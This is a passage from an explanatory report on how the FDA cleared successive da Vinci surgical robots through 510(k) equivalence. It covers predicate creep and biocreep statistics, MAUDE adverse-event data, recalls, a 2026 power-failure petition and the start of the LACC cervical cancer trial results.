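Intuitive made only small changes to the machine, updating its software to work with two heart instruments that the FDA had already cleared. There was far more evidence than in 2002. Intuitive compared the da Vinci 5 with the Xi in human cadavers and live dogs, and reviewed the literature on most of the nine operations, though its list of reviews doesn't include pacemaker leads. In one study it reviewed, Mori (2024), 0.7% of 6,962 patients died after robotic mitral valve repair, compared with 0.6% of an equal number whose surgeons opened the breastbone. The robotic operations took over an hour longer.

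Intuitive also used a national hospital database to match 1,507 robotic mitral repairs and 3,893 robotic bypass operations with the same numbers of conventional ones. It concluded that the results were equivalent. The operations took place between 2016 and 2023, and Intuitive did not file for clearance of the da Vinci 5 until 2023, so nearly all the robotic patients must have had surgery with an earlier model. Applying their results to the da Vinci 5 depends on the tests on cadavers and dogs and on the similarity of the designs.

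The FDA cleared the heart operations only with instruments that lack force feedback. The label also warns surgeons not to use the force-feedback needle driver in hysterectomy or myomectomy, because of a risk of vaginal bleeding that could require readmission or another procedure. The da Vinci had been cleared for stitching since 2000, so a comparison of tasks would have given no reason to expect this risk in those two operations.

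## Can every small step pass while the total change is unsafe?

By February 2009, when the FDA cleared the da Vinci Si, Intuitive had been comparing its robots with its own earlier ones for ten years. Each comparison covered only the latest change, so small differences could accumulate, which is known as predicate creep. Creep can involve new materials, a new power source or use on a new part of the body. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, point out that some creep is intended, since a process that cleared only identical devices would allow no innovation. Creep endangers patients only if the risk grows with the differences.

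### How the margins add up

Suppose 5% of patients have complications with the first device of some type. A regulator clears each new device if its complication rate is at most one percentage point above its predicate's, and every manufacturer uses the full allowance.

| Device | Complication rate | Points worse than its predicate | Points worse than the first device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | – | – |
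| 1st successor | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd successor | 7% | 1 | 2 |
| 4th successor | 9% | 1 | 4 |
| 8th successor | 13% | 1 | 8 |

If the first device's complication rate is p and each step allows it to worsen by d, the rate after n steps can reach p + n × d. Here that is 5 + 8 × 1 = 13%, so patients are more than twice as likely to have complications as with the first device, even though every device passed.

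If the regulator compares every device with the original instead, the limit stays at 6% and the second successor fails. But a fixed limit goes out of date. Once most devices on sale have a rate of 2%, a limit of 6% allows some very poor ones, so a careful regulator would also compare new devices with the best current ones.

The 13% is a worst case. Manufacturers usually try to improve their devices, and even if each new one were as likely to be a point better as a point worse, the chance that all eight would be worse is 1 in 256. But if that did happen, none of the eight comparisons would reveal the total decline.

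American law sets no such margin for devices. A new device has to be "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed one, so in principle d is zero. In practice, d is the largest worsening that the manufacturer's tests would miss. Bench tests don't measure complications, so nobody can quantify d for most robot clearances.

### What a small trial can miss

The trial behind the first da Vinci clearance had 113 patients in the robotic group and 132 in the comparison group. Suppose the true complication rate was 5% in both. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

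√[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = √[0.05 × 0.95 × (1/113 + 1/132)] ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 5.5 points.

So even if both groups had the same complication rate in the trial, the robot could plausibly have been 5.5 percentage points worse, which would more than double the risk. The formula is approximate here because a 5% rate means only six or seven complications in each group. If the robot had doubled the rate to 10%, a trial of this size would have had about a two-in-three chance of showing no statistically significant difference. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 3,650 patients in each group.

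Results from 245 patients can look "comparable" even if the risk has risen by an amount several times larger than the one-point steps in the table. This is not evidence that the da Vinci doubled the risk.

If a regulator accepts the lack of a significant difference as proof of equivalence, small studies are easier to pass than large ones. Researchers avoid this with a non-inferiority trial, in which they set in advance the largest worsening they will accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. With a margin of one point, a robot exactly as safe as laparoscopy would have failed a trial of 245 patients about 95% of the time. But even large, well-designed non-inferiority trials allow some worsening, which can also add up over a series of steps.

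### Biocreep in drug trials

Statisticians call this problem "biocreep". In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson describe a series of trials in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one before, until researchers accept a drug that doesn't work or even does harm. Gladstone and Vach (2014) write in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* that researchers typically set the margin to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect. If they compared each new drug only with the one just before it, only an eighth of the original effect might be left after three generations.

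Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of trials in 2010 and found that biocreep was rare, except when the older treatment worked less well in the new trial than it had in earlier ones. This is called a failure of the "constancy assumption". If bacteria had become resistant to an older antibiotic, for example, a new drug could match it while doing very little. But Gladstone and Vach studied registered and published trials and concluded that the chosen margins did not, on average, protect against a loss of effect.

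The constancy assumption is harder to defend for surgical robots than for most drugs. A robot's results depend on the surgeon's experience, so a hospital that has just bought one may have more complications than the hospitals that tested it. The operations also changed, from gallbladder removal to cancer surgery.

Fleming (2007) explains in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* that comparisons are most reliable when several good trials have shown that the older treatment has a large effect and have measured that effect precisely in a similar setting. A chain of drugs often starts with trials against a placebo, but the da Vinci's chain started with camera holders and hand tools, so the simulation result is not very reassuring here.

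Badly run trials make biocreep more likely. If a trial is too insensitive to tell a good treatment from a bad one, the two groups will look alike. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, note that this can count as success in a non-inferiority trial, but would count as failure in a trial meant to show that a treatment is better. The groups also look more alike when patients switch treatments, as happens in surgery when the surgeon finishes a robotic operation by hand. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch, the chance of accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

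Biocreep can affect even devices that go through clinical trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of this when researchers test new stents or heart valves only against the previous generation. Some of those trials used relative margins above 1.5, so a device could pass with one and a half times as many bad outcomes as the old one. Because relative margins compound, three steps at 1.5 could raise a 5% rate of bad outcomes to 7.5%, then 11.3%, then 16.9%.

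One remedy is to keep the same high-quality comparator for every new treatment, as *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends for antibiotics. Another is to base the margin partly on the older drug's original placebo trials, as *A victim of its own progress* proposes for migraine drugs.

Intuitive has sometimes used a comparator from outside the chain of robots. For a clearance in May 2024, it used insurance claims to compare survival after robotic and non-robotic prostate removal. It reported that the robotic patients did no worse by a non-inferiority test, according to Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000); da Vinci X Surgical System (IS4200)* (2024). The study was retrospective, but this kind of comparison could show if survival had been getting slightly worse with each new robot, which a comparison with the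 previous model could not.

### The ancestors of the da Vinci Si

Lefkovich and Rothenberg looked for predicate creep in the da Vinci Si's chain of predicates. They started with the predicates named in its public summary, looked up the predicates of those devices, and continued back as far as the FDA's records allowed. Then they compared product codes, the three-letter labels that group devices with the same intended use and technology. A device should share its predicate's code if the two are really alike, so they treated a new code as a sign that a new use or technology had entered the chain.

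They counted 50 unique devices under 15 product codes, although their table lists only 48, including the Si. The oldest is a 1981 machine for freezing tissue. Others include ultrasonic shears, microwave systems for destroying tissue, and a gauze dissector that Intuitive had named as a predicate for Monarch. The da Vinci combines these separate lines of simpler devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg concluded that the chain contained both small steps and large jumps in complexity.

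Product codes are a rough guide, though. One ancestor, a pair of forceps that seals tissue with electric current, has a code for syringes that inflate balloons. The da Vinci's 2005 gynaecology clearance has a different code from the filings around it, although Intuitive reported no change to the robot. But the 2002 heart surgery clearance has the same code as the original da Vinci, so this method would miss one of the largest extensions of the robot's use.

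A new code isn't proof of danger either. Monarch has the code for a laparoscope, and the first da Vinci has one for computer-controlled surgical instruments. That is probably the most important change of code in the whole tree, and Intuitive ran a randomised trial for that step. Lefkovich and Rothenberg say they did not test whether the creep they found was harmful. They also did not establish whether the FDA or the manufacturer had chosen each code.

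They suggest using such maps to find the large jumps, where the FDA could ask for more evidence, "such as a small clinical trial". That would be better than a bench test, but it would reliably detect only a large increase in complications.

*A 510(k) ancestry of robotic surgical systems* (Liebeskind, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examined the evidence behind robot clearances more directly. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, it found that only 19 clearances (7.3%) provided clinical data and 73 (27.9%) provided no supporting data at all. The percentages imply a total of 262 clearances. Clinical data were therefore about as rare for robots as for other devices, since the FDA asked for them in fewer than 10% of submissions. The count of 73 is high for machines this complex, though it may include filings whose evidence never became public, because many older clearances have no published summary.

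### A hip assembled from other hips

A new device can also take different features from different predicates, as the ASR XL did. This artificial hip, made by DePuy, has a metal ball that moves inside a metal cup. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, which normally requires premarket approval. But they were a type of device from before 1976, and the law let manufacturers clear such devices by equivalence until the FDA either called for premarket approval or moved them to a lower class. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) reports that 19 types of Class III device could still be cleared this way at the end of 2012.

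The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing it unusually often. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. By then the registry for England and Wales had found that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. Redberg explained in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that the metal parts can also release chromium into the blood.

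Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL back through 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 hip socket components and 15 heads and sleeves. Lefkovich and Rothenberg explain that the ASR XL combined three characteristics from different predicates, and that nobody tested the combination in patients before it went on sale. Good results with a cup in one implant and a ball in another don't show how the two will wear against each other.

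Lefkovich and Rothenberg call these "split predicates". The FDA uses the term only for combining two predicates with different intended uses, which it now forbids. The agency sometimes allowed this before its 2014 guidance, according to FDA Law Blog's *Choice of Secondary Predicate versus Reference Devices in a 510(k) Submission* (2022). Manufacturers may still combine features of several predicates that share an intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a dialysis catheter has an outer section like one predicate's and a tip like another's. The ASR XL's ancestors were all hip components, so the ban on split predicates would not necessarily have prevented its clearance.

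Joint registries exposed the problem by comparing the ASR XL with hip replacements in general. This is close to the fixed comparison in the worked example, because the standard did not change each time DePuy changed its design.

### Thirty-three ancestors behind a mesh

Surgical mesh, a fabric that supports weak tissue, as in a hernia repair, shows how long these chains can get. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Public records listed the predicates of 74. A typical mesh had just one predicate, but that one had its own predicates, and so on. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. If each generation added one percentage point to a complication rate, seven generations would raise it from 5% to 12%.

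Nearly all the meshes descended from six pre-1976 products. One of them, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. Zargar and Carr checked the public evidence for the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants and found no clinical data for any of them.

Only three ancestors, fewer than 1% of the devices in the network, had been recalled because of serious flaws in design or materials, but 12 of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of them. Timing helps to explain this. The recalled meshes had been on the market for three to five years before their recall, and manufacturers typically cited predicates about four and a half years old. A harm that takes five years to appear can therefore be discovered after the next generation is already on sale.

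A new mesh related to a recalled one does not necessarily have the same flaw. Its manufacturer may have copied the recalled mesh's weave but replaced the coating that failed. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it is hard to tell how far flaws pass from one device to the next, and they did not compare injuries among patients with different meshes.

### Do recalled predicates lead to more recalls?

Two studies in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023 looked at what happened to devices whose predicates had been recalled. A recall is a correction or removal of a faulty device, graded from Class I, the most serious, to Class III. Most recalls are voluntary, and a recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate.

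*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. This figure doesn't measure how risky it is for a manufacturer to use such a predicate, because it counts only devices that were recalled. The study therefore also examined 265 later devices that had used the recalled ones as predicates, and compared them with matched controls. The devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as the controls to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

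Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied a much larger group, 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. They used software to extract the predicates from public documents and counted both Class I and Class II recalls. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. That is a large increase given the average risk of 11.4%, but the estimate is uncertain (the interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points) and applies to only 0.8% of the devices.

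Neither study shows that the predicate caused the later recall. Some kinds of device are more likely to fail, and their predicates are usually of the same kind. A company with poor quality control may have both its old and its new products recalled. Matching may not remove these differences. Kadakia's statement to Medical Xpress (2023) that using unsafe devices as a basis for new ones "increases future risks to patient safety" goes further than the study supports.

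Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised two other objections in an interview with Schmitt (2023) in *Expert*. He said that companies often correct a recalled device and make it safe again, and that many recalls are for minor corrections. The first objection applies to both studies, but the second has less force against Kadakia's, which counted only Class I recalls. The cause of a recall also matters, because a new device can inherit a bad design but not a contaminated batch or a misprinted label. The FDA made a similar distinction in a draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), which advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls.

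Two of Everhart's other findings fit the hip and mesh cases. First, devices with more predicates had more recalls. The University of Minnesota suggested in its summary of the research that unusual combinations of features may cause unexpected problems. Complex devices may also cite more predicates and have more parts that can fail. Second, devices had slightly fewer recalls when their newest predicate was older, possibly because there had been more time for the predicate's faults to appear.

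McCarty (2023), in *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*, reported that Everhart and colleagues found no clear link between recalls and technological differences between a device and its predicates. This is some evidence that the FDA handles individual steps reasonably well. It is limited evidence about predicate creep, because they compared each device only with the predicates it cited. To test for creep, researchers would have to measure how much each device differed from the first device in its chain, and then check whether patients did worse as that difference grew.

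## What do the accident reports and recalls show?

If robots had become worse for patients with each new model, the accident reports might have shown some sign of it. The FDA keeps these reports in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public database of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The database is useful for learning how robots fail, but not for measuring how often they do.

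### How a report reaches MAUDE

According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, what a hospital must report depends on how badly the patient is harmed. If an instrument burns a patient's bowel during a robotic operation and the patient dies, a hospital that suspects the device must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital only has to tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. If the instrument breaks but hurts nobody, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone.

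The manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It has 30 days to report after learning of the event, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Doctors and patients can also file reports, but few do. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports on surgical robots between 2000 and 2013, so most of what the FDA knows about a robot's failures comes from the company that sells it.

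The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. Many events go unreported. A surgeon who regards a burn as an ordinary complication, for example, may not report it to the manufacturer. One event can also produce several records if the reporter blames more than one device. The cause is often uncertain, because a reporter only needs to suspect the device and the FDA may be unable to check. MAUDE also has no count of operations, so a rise in reports may only mean that surgeons are using the robot more.

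A study of some 4.4 million device reports found that manufacturers also frequently missed the 30-day reporting deadline, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

### Fourteen years of robot reports

The most thorough study of the robot reports is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016). They wrote software to search 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013, removed duplicates, and extracted the type of operation, the fault and the harm from the written descriptions. They checked the software's results by hand.

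They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The remaining 1,028 had no clear category. In 160 cases, the reporter described an injury but filed it as a malfunction or "other". American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period, so there were roughly six reports per 1,000 operations.

Almost half the reports concerned damaged cables, power supplies and other faults that the researchers could not place in a more specific group. The main groups were these:

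| Fault | Reports | Filed as injuries | Filed as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moving or switching on or off unexpectedly, or not working | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss of video or a blurred image | 275 | 18 | 0 |

Some events appear in more than one row. Arcing was the most harmful fault in the table, with an injury in about one report in six. System errors and video problems seldom injured anyone directly, but they accounted for 59% of the cases in which surgeons had to finish the operation without the robot. Many system errors occur because the robot's safety mechanisms stop it when they detect a problem.

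### Did the robots become more dangerous?

The number of reports the FDA received each year rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose tenfold. In 2013, the agency received reports of 58 deaths, 938 injuries and 4,124 malfunctions.

Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the number of events by the number of operations, counting each event in the year it happened, not the year of the report. On this measure, injuries and deaths stayed roughly level from 2007 onwards, averaging 83.4 per 100,000 operations (95% confidence interval 74.2 to 92.7), or about one in 1,200.

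The rate could have stayed level despite the surge in reports in 2013 only if many of that year's reports were about earlier operations. At 83.4 per 100,000 operations, the 996 deaths and injuries reported in 2013 would require about 1.2 million operations, and surgeons had done only 1.75 million in all 14 years. So a search of MAUDE at the end of 2012 would have found only about a third of the deaths and injuries that the researchers counted a year later.

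This is good evidence against the claim that the rising totals showed robots becoming more dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that the risk stayed the same. What MAUDE can give is

reported rate = true rate × share of events reported.

The reported rate would not have changed if the true rate had doubled while the share of events reported fell by half. It would also have looked level if safety and reporting had improved together. The mix of operations was changing too. Surgeons were gaining experience, which should have lowered the rate, and some were taking on harder cases, which would have raised it.

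A study by Lucas and colleagues, as summarized by Alemzadeh and colleagues, provides a little direct evidence on successive models. It covered 1,914 reports on the first da Vinci and the da Vinci S. Malfunctions and switches to open surgery fell with newer machines and more experience. The number of injuries did not change, and the number of deaths rose, though surgeons were also doing far more operations.

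The true rates are almost certainly higher than the reported ones. Hospitals that published their own records had malfunctions in 3% of robotic operations on average, about six times the rate in MAUDE. The researchers also took the number of operations from Intuitive's annual reports and investor presentations and used the higher figure when two disagreed, which lowered their rates. They therefore describe their results as lower bounds.

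Heart, chest, and head and neck surgery had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Surgeons in the first group also switched from the robot to another method about three times as often. Reported injuries were 91.0 per 100,000 in the first group and 71.5 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap in deaths between specialties may have little to do with the robot, since heart operations are dangerous whichever tools the surgeon uses, and the study had no comparison with operations done without a robot. Of the 86 deaths reported by the end of 2012, reporters attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff, and gave no cause for almost a third. By contrast, 62% of the injuries involved a malfunction. The specialty still matters for how the FDA cleared the robot's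 uses, because a comparison of surgical tasks does not account for how much harm the same malfunction could do in different operations. A frozen arm that delays a hysterectomy by a few minutes could do far more harm next to a beating heart.

### The FDA's response in 2013

The FDA received 3,697 reports from January to 3 November 2013, compared with 1,595 in all of 2012, according to Insurance Journal's *Doctor Training Questioned in Wake of Robotic-Surgery Deaths, Injuries* (2013). The agency thought wider use, media coverage and recalls might explain the rise. Intuitive also changed its reporting practices in 2012, mainly for broken instrument cables, and Alemzadeh and colleagues found that reports of broken instruments rose suddenly from the middle of that year.

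Medtech Insight's *FDA Investigates Adverse Events Reported With Da Vinci Robot* explains that the increase led the FDA to survey surgeons through MedSun, its network for monitoring devices in hospitals. Only 11 surgeons took part. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA report*, each had done between 70 and 600 operations with the da Vinci, and they credited it with fewer complications and faster recovery than open surgery. But they found the controls hard to learn and the training inconsistent. MassDevice's *FDA report puts spotlight back on Intuitive Surgical's adverse events spike* lists their recommendations, which included mandatory simulator training and better touch feedback. The FDA cautioned against drawing conclusions about the robot's wider performance from the survey alone. The surgeons were also probably less critical of the robot than those who had stopped using it.

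The inspection of Intuitive's factory that spring produced firmer evidence. In its *Warning Letter* (2013), dated 16 July, the FDA listed four occasions on which Intuitive had written to hospitals to reduce a risk to patients without reporting this to the agency within ten working days, as the law requires. Three of them dated from October 2011:

- Intuitive advised surgeons on using the insulating covers for its electric scissors, after reports of burns.
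- It told hospitals that the FDA had not cleared the robot for removing the thyroid, an operation for which the robot had been promoted.
- It gave instructions on inspecting the tubes that guide the instruments, flushing the instruments, and moving the robot between buildings.

The fourth was in January 2013, when Intuitive sent new instructions for mouth and throat surgery that included a warning against use in children. Intuitive reported all four to the FDA on 19 April 2013, during the inspection and about 18 months after the first three. The FDA had raised the same kind of violation with the company in 2002 and 2008.

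The inspector also found that surgeons commonly cleaned the electric instruments with the tips still inside the patient, and that Intuitive knew this had caused injuries. The company had filed 82 reports about it in 2010 and 2011. It had put a warning in the instructions but could not produce documents showing that its engineers had considered the practice when designing the instruments. The FDA closed the case on 25 April 2014, saying Intuitive had addressed the violations, as Hollis reported in *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical's Warning on Field Corrections*.

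Researchers also found injuries that had never been reported to the FDA. A team led by the surgeon Martin Makary searched several databases for robotic operations that had gone wrong. KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* reports that the team found 71 deaths and 174 injuries in the FDA's records over nearly 12 years. The team also found eight cases that had not been properly reported, including five for which nobody had filed a report. In *Robotic surgery complications may be under-reported*, Makary told Urology Times that 245 reports was a very low number for a complex technology used over a million times.

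The five missing cases show that serious events could go unreported, but not how many did, because the researchers could find only cases that were recorded elsewhere.

### How a pair of scissors burned patients

The scissors in the FDA's warning letter illustrate how a fault comes to light. Their blades carry an electric current, and a disposable cover insulates the section just behind the blades so the current can leave only at the blades. If the cover has a tear or hole, the current can jump to nearby tissue and burn it, and that tissue may be out of the camera's view.

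Intuitive received 134 complaints about the covers in 2010 and 2011 and filed 83 device reports, according to BioSpace's *FDA: Intuitive Surgical, Inc. Failed to Report Warning*. In October 2011 the company wrote to hospitals, advising surgeons to avoid knocking instruments together, fit the cover carefully, straighten the instrument's wrist before pulling it out, and stay below the maximum power setting. The recall covered 50,000 boxes of ten covers, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall EndoWrist MCS Tip Cover Accessory* (2013). The agency posted it on 29 May 2013, and it ended the next day. The FDA gave "device design" as the cause, but the recall asked surgeons to take more care and did not change the design.

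Meanwhile, Intuitive had found a second way for current to leak from the same scissors. Its *Urgent Medical Device Notification* (2013) explained that cleaning and sterilising the scissors between operations could cause tiny cracks near the end of the shaft. Current could escape through these cracks, which the surgical team might not be able to see. Intuitive's engineers found the cracks while testing an unrelated design change.

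The company then reviewed five years of complaints about burns and found 26 that the cracks might explain, a rate of 0.0024%. Someone had examined the scissors after an injury and found cracks in only one case, and laboratory tests on that pair detected no leak. The figure of 26 could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low because it includes only burns that someone had complained about.

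The recall affected about 132,000 pairs of scissors. Hospitals could keep using them, with precautions, until replacements arrived, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall 8 mm Monopolar Curved Scissors* (2013). The recall ended on 1 May 2014. Intuitive took $77 million in charges that year for liability claims over the scissors and their covers, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA weighs in on Intuitive Surgical recall of da Vinci vessel sealer*.

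Accident reports helped with the first fault because damage to the covers was often visible and surgeons could connect it with the burns. They were little help with the second because surgeons could report a burn but had no way of seeing the crack, which took a laboratory test to find.

### Reports and recalls up to 2026

The number of reports has grown sharply since then. The FDA's *TPLC* ("total product life cycle") page gives yearly totals for product code NAY, which covers the da Vinci and similar robots. The FDA received 1,997 reports in 2021, 12,872 in 2024 and 49,305 in 2025, then another 33,444 by September 2026.

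The FDA doesn't explain why reports nearly quadrupled in 2025. The details suggest that minor damage to instruments accounts for much of the total. Since 2021, some 43,000 reports, more than a third, have described material that was split, cut or torn. About 77% of all the reports recorded no symptoms in the patient, and another 18% had too little information to tell. Bleeding appeared in 1,444 reports and burns in 214. A change in what manufacturers report would explain the jump better than a sudden collapse in safety, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it.

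The same page lists 31 recalls posted between November 2021 and July 2026, of which 29 were Intuitive's. Eleven of those came in 2026. Only one of Intuitive's recalls was in Class I, the most serious. It covered gray cartridges for a surgical stapler used with the da Vinci. The stapler could indicate that it had finished firing when the line of staples across a blood vessel was incomplete, so the vessel could bleed. Intuitive Surgical (2026) told hospitals that it knew of five serious incidents by 23 February. MedTech Dive reports that one patient died, in December 2025, and four were seriously injured, and that the FDA had cleared the stapler and its cartridges through 510(k) in 2021. Intuitive was still investigating the cause when it announced the recall in March.

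Another recall involved a faulty test that was meant to address an earlier problem. In 2022 Intuitive responded to failures of a screw mechanism in the robot's arms by introducing a test that technicians could run at the hospital to find screws that had bent and might break. Because of a software error, the test did not tell technicians whether an arm had passed or failed, so arms that had failed stayed in use. Intuitive told hospitals to stop using the affected robots in November 2025. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), the recall covered 219 units across three models, the X, the Xi and the da Vinci 5. When successive robots share parts and maintenance procedures, there is a risk that one faulty test will affect several models.

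Recalls can also take years to complete. In April 2019 Intuitive warned hospitals that friction in some robot arms could make an instrument hesitate or jerk. It had to inspect 270 arms on 100 robots, and the recall did not end until April 2024, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Xi Surgical System, IS4200* (2020).

### The petition over power failures

On 4 February 2026 an advocacy group called Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety (HARMS) asked the FDA to seek a Class I recall of every da Vinci 5. In their *Citizen Petition* (2026), Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon argue that the robot can lose power during surgery and take a long time to restart, leaving the surgeon without a picture or control of the instruments. The da Vinci 5 has a built-in pump that inflates the abdomen with gas to make room for surgery. The pump shares the robot's power supply,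 so the abdomen could also deflate if the power failed.

The group searched MAUDE for da Vinci reports that mentioned power problems, and narrowed the results with 16 keywords such as "aborted" and "hospitalization". The search returned 2,435 reports, of which the FDA had received 928 since the start of 2025. Fifty of those listed the da Vinci 5's clearance number. The group read them and judged that at least 17 and possibly 35 were about the problem in the petition.

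The search probably missed some events, since many reports list no clearance number or the wrong one. But keywords like "hospitalization" also favour serious cases, and the group had no count of da Vinci 5 operations, so it couldn't calculate a rate from the 17 or 35 reports. Most of the 15 reports it quotes mention no injury. Elsewhere, the petition cites an injured gallbladder and a patient whom staff had to move to another hospital. These are real harms, but a Class I recall requires a "reasonable probability" of serious harm or death, and a handful of cases can't establish that without the number of operations.

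Much of the petition relies on a letter that Intuitive sent to its American customers in December 2024. According to the petition, Intuitive acknowledged that fluctuations in a hospital's power supply could interrupt the robot repeatedly and damage its circuit boards. Intuitive advised hospitals to unplug parts of the robot every day, switch circuit breakers off and on, or buy a backup power supply. HARMS argues that Intuitive should have fixed the robot instead of leaving the problem to hospitals.

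Intuitive had already defended the letter before HARMS filed the petition. In January, in its *Clarification Regarding December 2024 Customer Communication* (2026), the company blamed the interruptions on the hospitals' power. It described the letter as a reminder of existing instructions and said the letter identified no new hazard. Intuitive had since updated the software, and it reported no related complaints in more than 36,000 operations after the latest update. That is encouraging, but zero events in 36,000 operations is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 12,000, and some interruptions may have gone unreported.

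Intuitive's explanation also covers only some of the reports in the petition. In several, the hospital lost power and the robot did not restart properly. In others, the robot seems to have shut down by itself. One surgeon was removing lymph nodes around large blood vessels in the chest when the robot announced that it was about to restart. The screens went black and the arms froze. The surgeon finished the operation after the restart, but unreliable hospital power does not obviously explain why the robot restarted. HARMS treats both kinds of failure as a single defect, which makes its case look more uniform than it is.

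The FDA does not appear to have replied publicly. As of September 2026, the agency's list for product code NAY showed no Class I recall of the da Vinci 5 itself.

### Harms that nobody would report

Surgeons and nurses noticed most of these faults because something broke, sparked or went dark in front of them. MAUDE collects such events reasonably well, but it will mostly miss a cancer that returns years later.

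Suppose surgeons use a robot to remove tumours from 100,000 patients, and the cancer comes back in 11% of them instead of the 10% expected with another kind of surgery. The robot has then caused 1,000 extra recurrences, twelve times the 83 injuries and deaths typically reported to MAUDE for that many operations. But cancer often returns after surgery, so a surgeon who sees a recurrence has no reason to suspect the robot or file a report. Stricter reporting rules would not help, because nobody could tell which 1,000 of the 11,000 recurrences the robot caused. To find the difference, researchers would have to follow similar patients who had the operation without a robot.

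## What did clinical trials find once they were run?

In 2018 researchers reported that patients with cervical cancer were more likely to relapse and die if surgeons operated through small cuts instead of one large one. Their trial, LACC (Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer), tested radical hysterectomy, in which the surgeon removes the womb, the cervix, the tissue around them and the upper part of the vagina. Surgeons can do this as open surgery or as minimally invasive surgery, with or without a robot.

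Before the trial, minimally invasive surgery had become the usual method, accounting for nearly 75% of these operations according to Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques*. In *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard*, Salehi and Falconer (2025) attribute much of this to the robot. Surgeons treating gynaecological cancers, they write, took up minimally invasive methods in large numbers only after the FDA cleared the da Vinci for gynaecology in 2005.

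At the time, expert panels and several observational studies favoured minimally invasive surgery. The favourable publications in Intuitive's 2016 gynaecology filing also covered radical hysterectomy, among other operations.

### The LACC trial

The trial began in 2008 and involved 33 hospitals worldwide. Researchers randomly assigned women with early-stage cervical cancer to minimally invasive or open surgery. Their main measure was disease-free survival at 4.5 years, the share of women whose cancer had not returned or killed them by then. They set a non-inferiority margin of 7.2 percentage points and planned to enrol 740 women. They stopped enrolling in 2017, at 631 women, after the safety monitoring committee saw more deaths in the minimally invasive group.

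Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues (2018) published the first results in the New England Journal of Medicine, in *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*. Ramirez, Robledo and colleagues (2024) reported the final results, with longer follow-up, in *LACC Trial*.

| Outcome | Minimally invasive (319 women) | Open (312 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free at 4.5 years, first report | 86.0% | 96.5% |
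| Alive at 3 years, first report | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Disease-free at 4.5 years, final report | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Alive at 4.5 years, final report | 90.6% | 96.2% |

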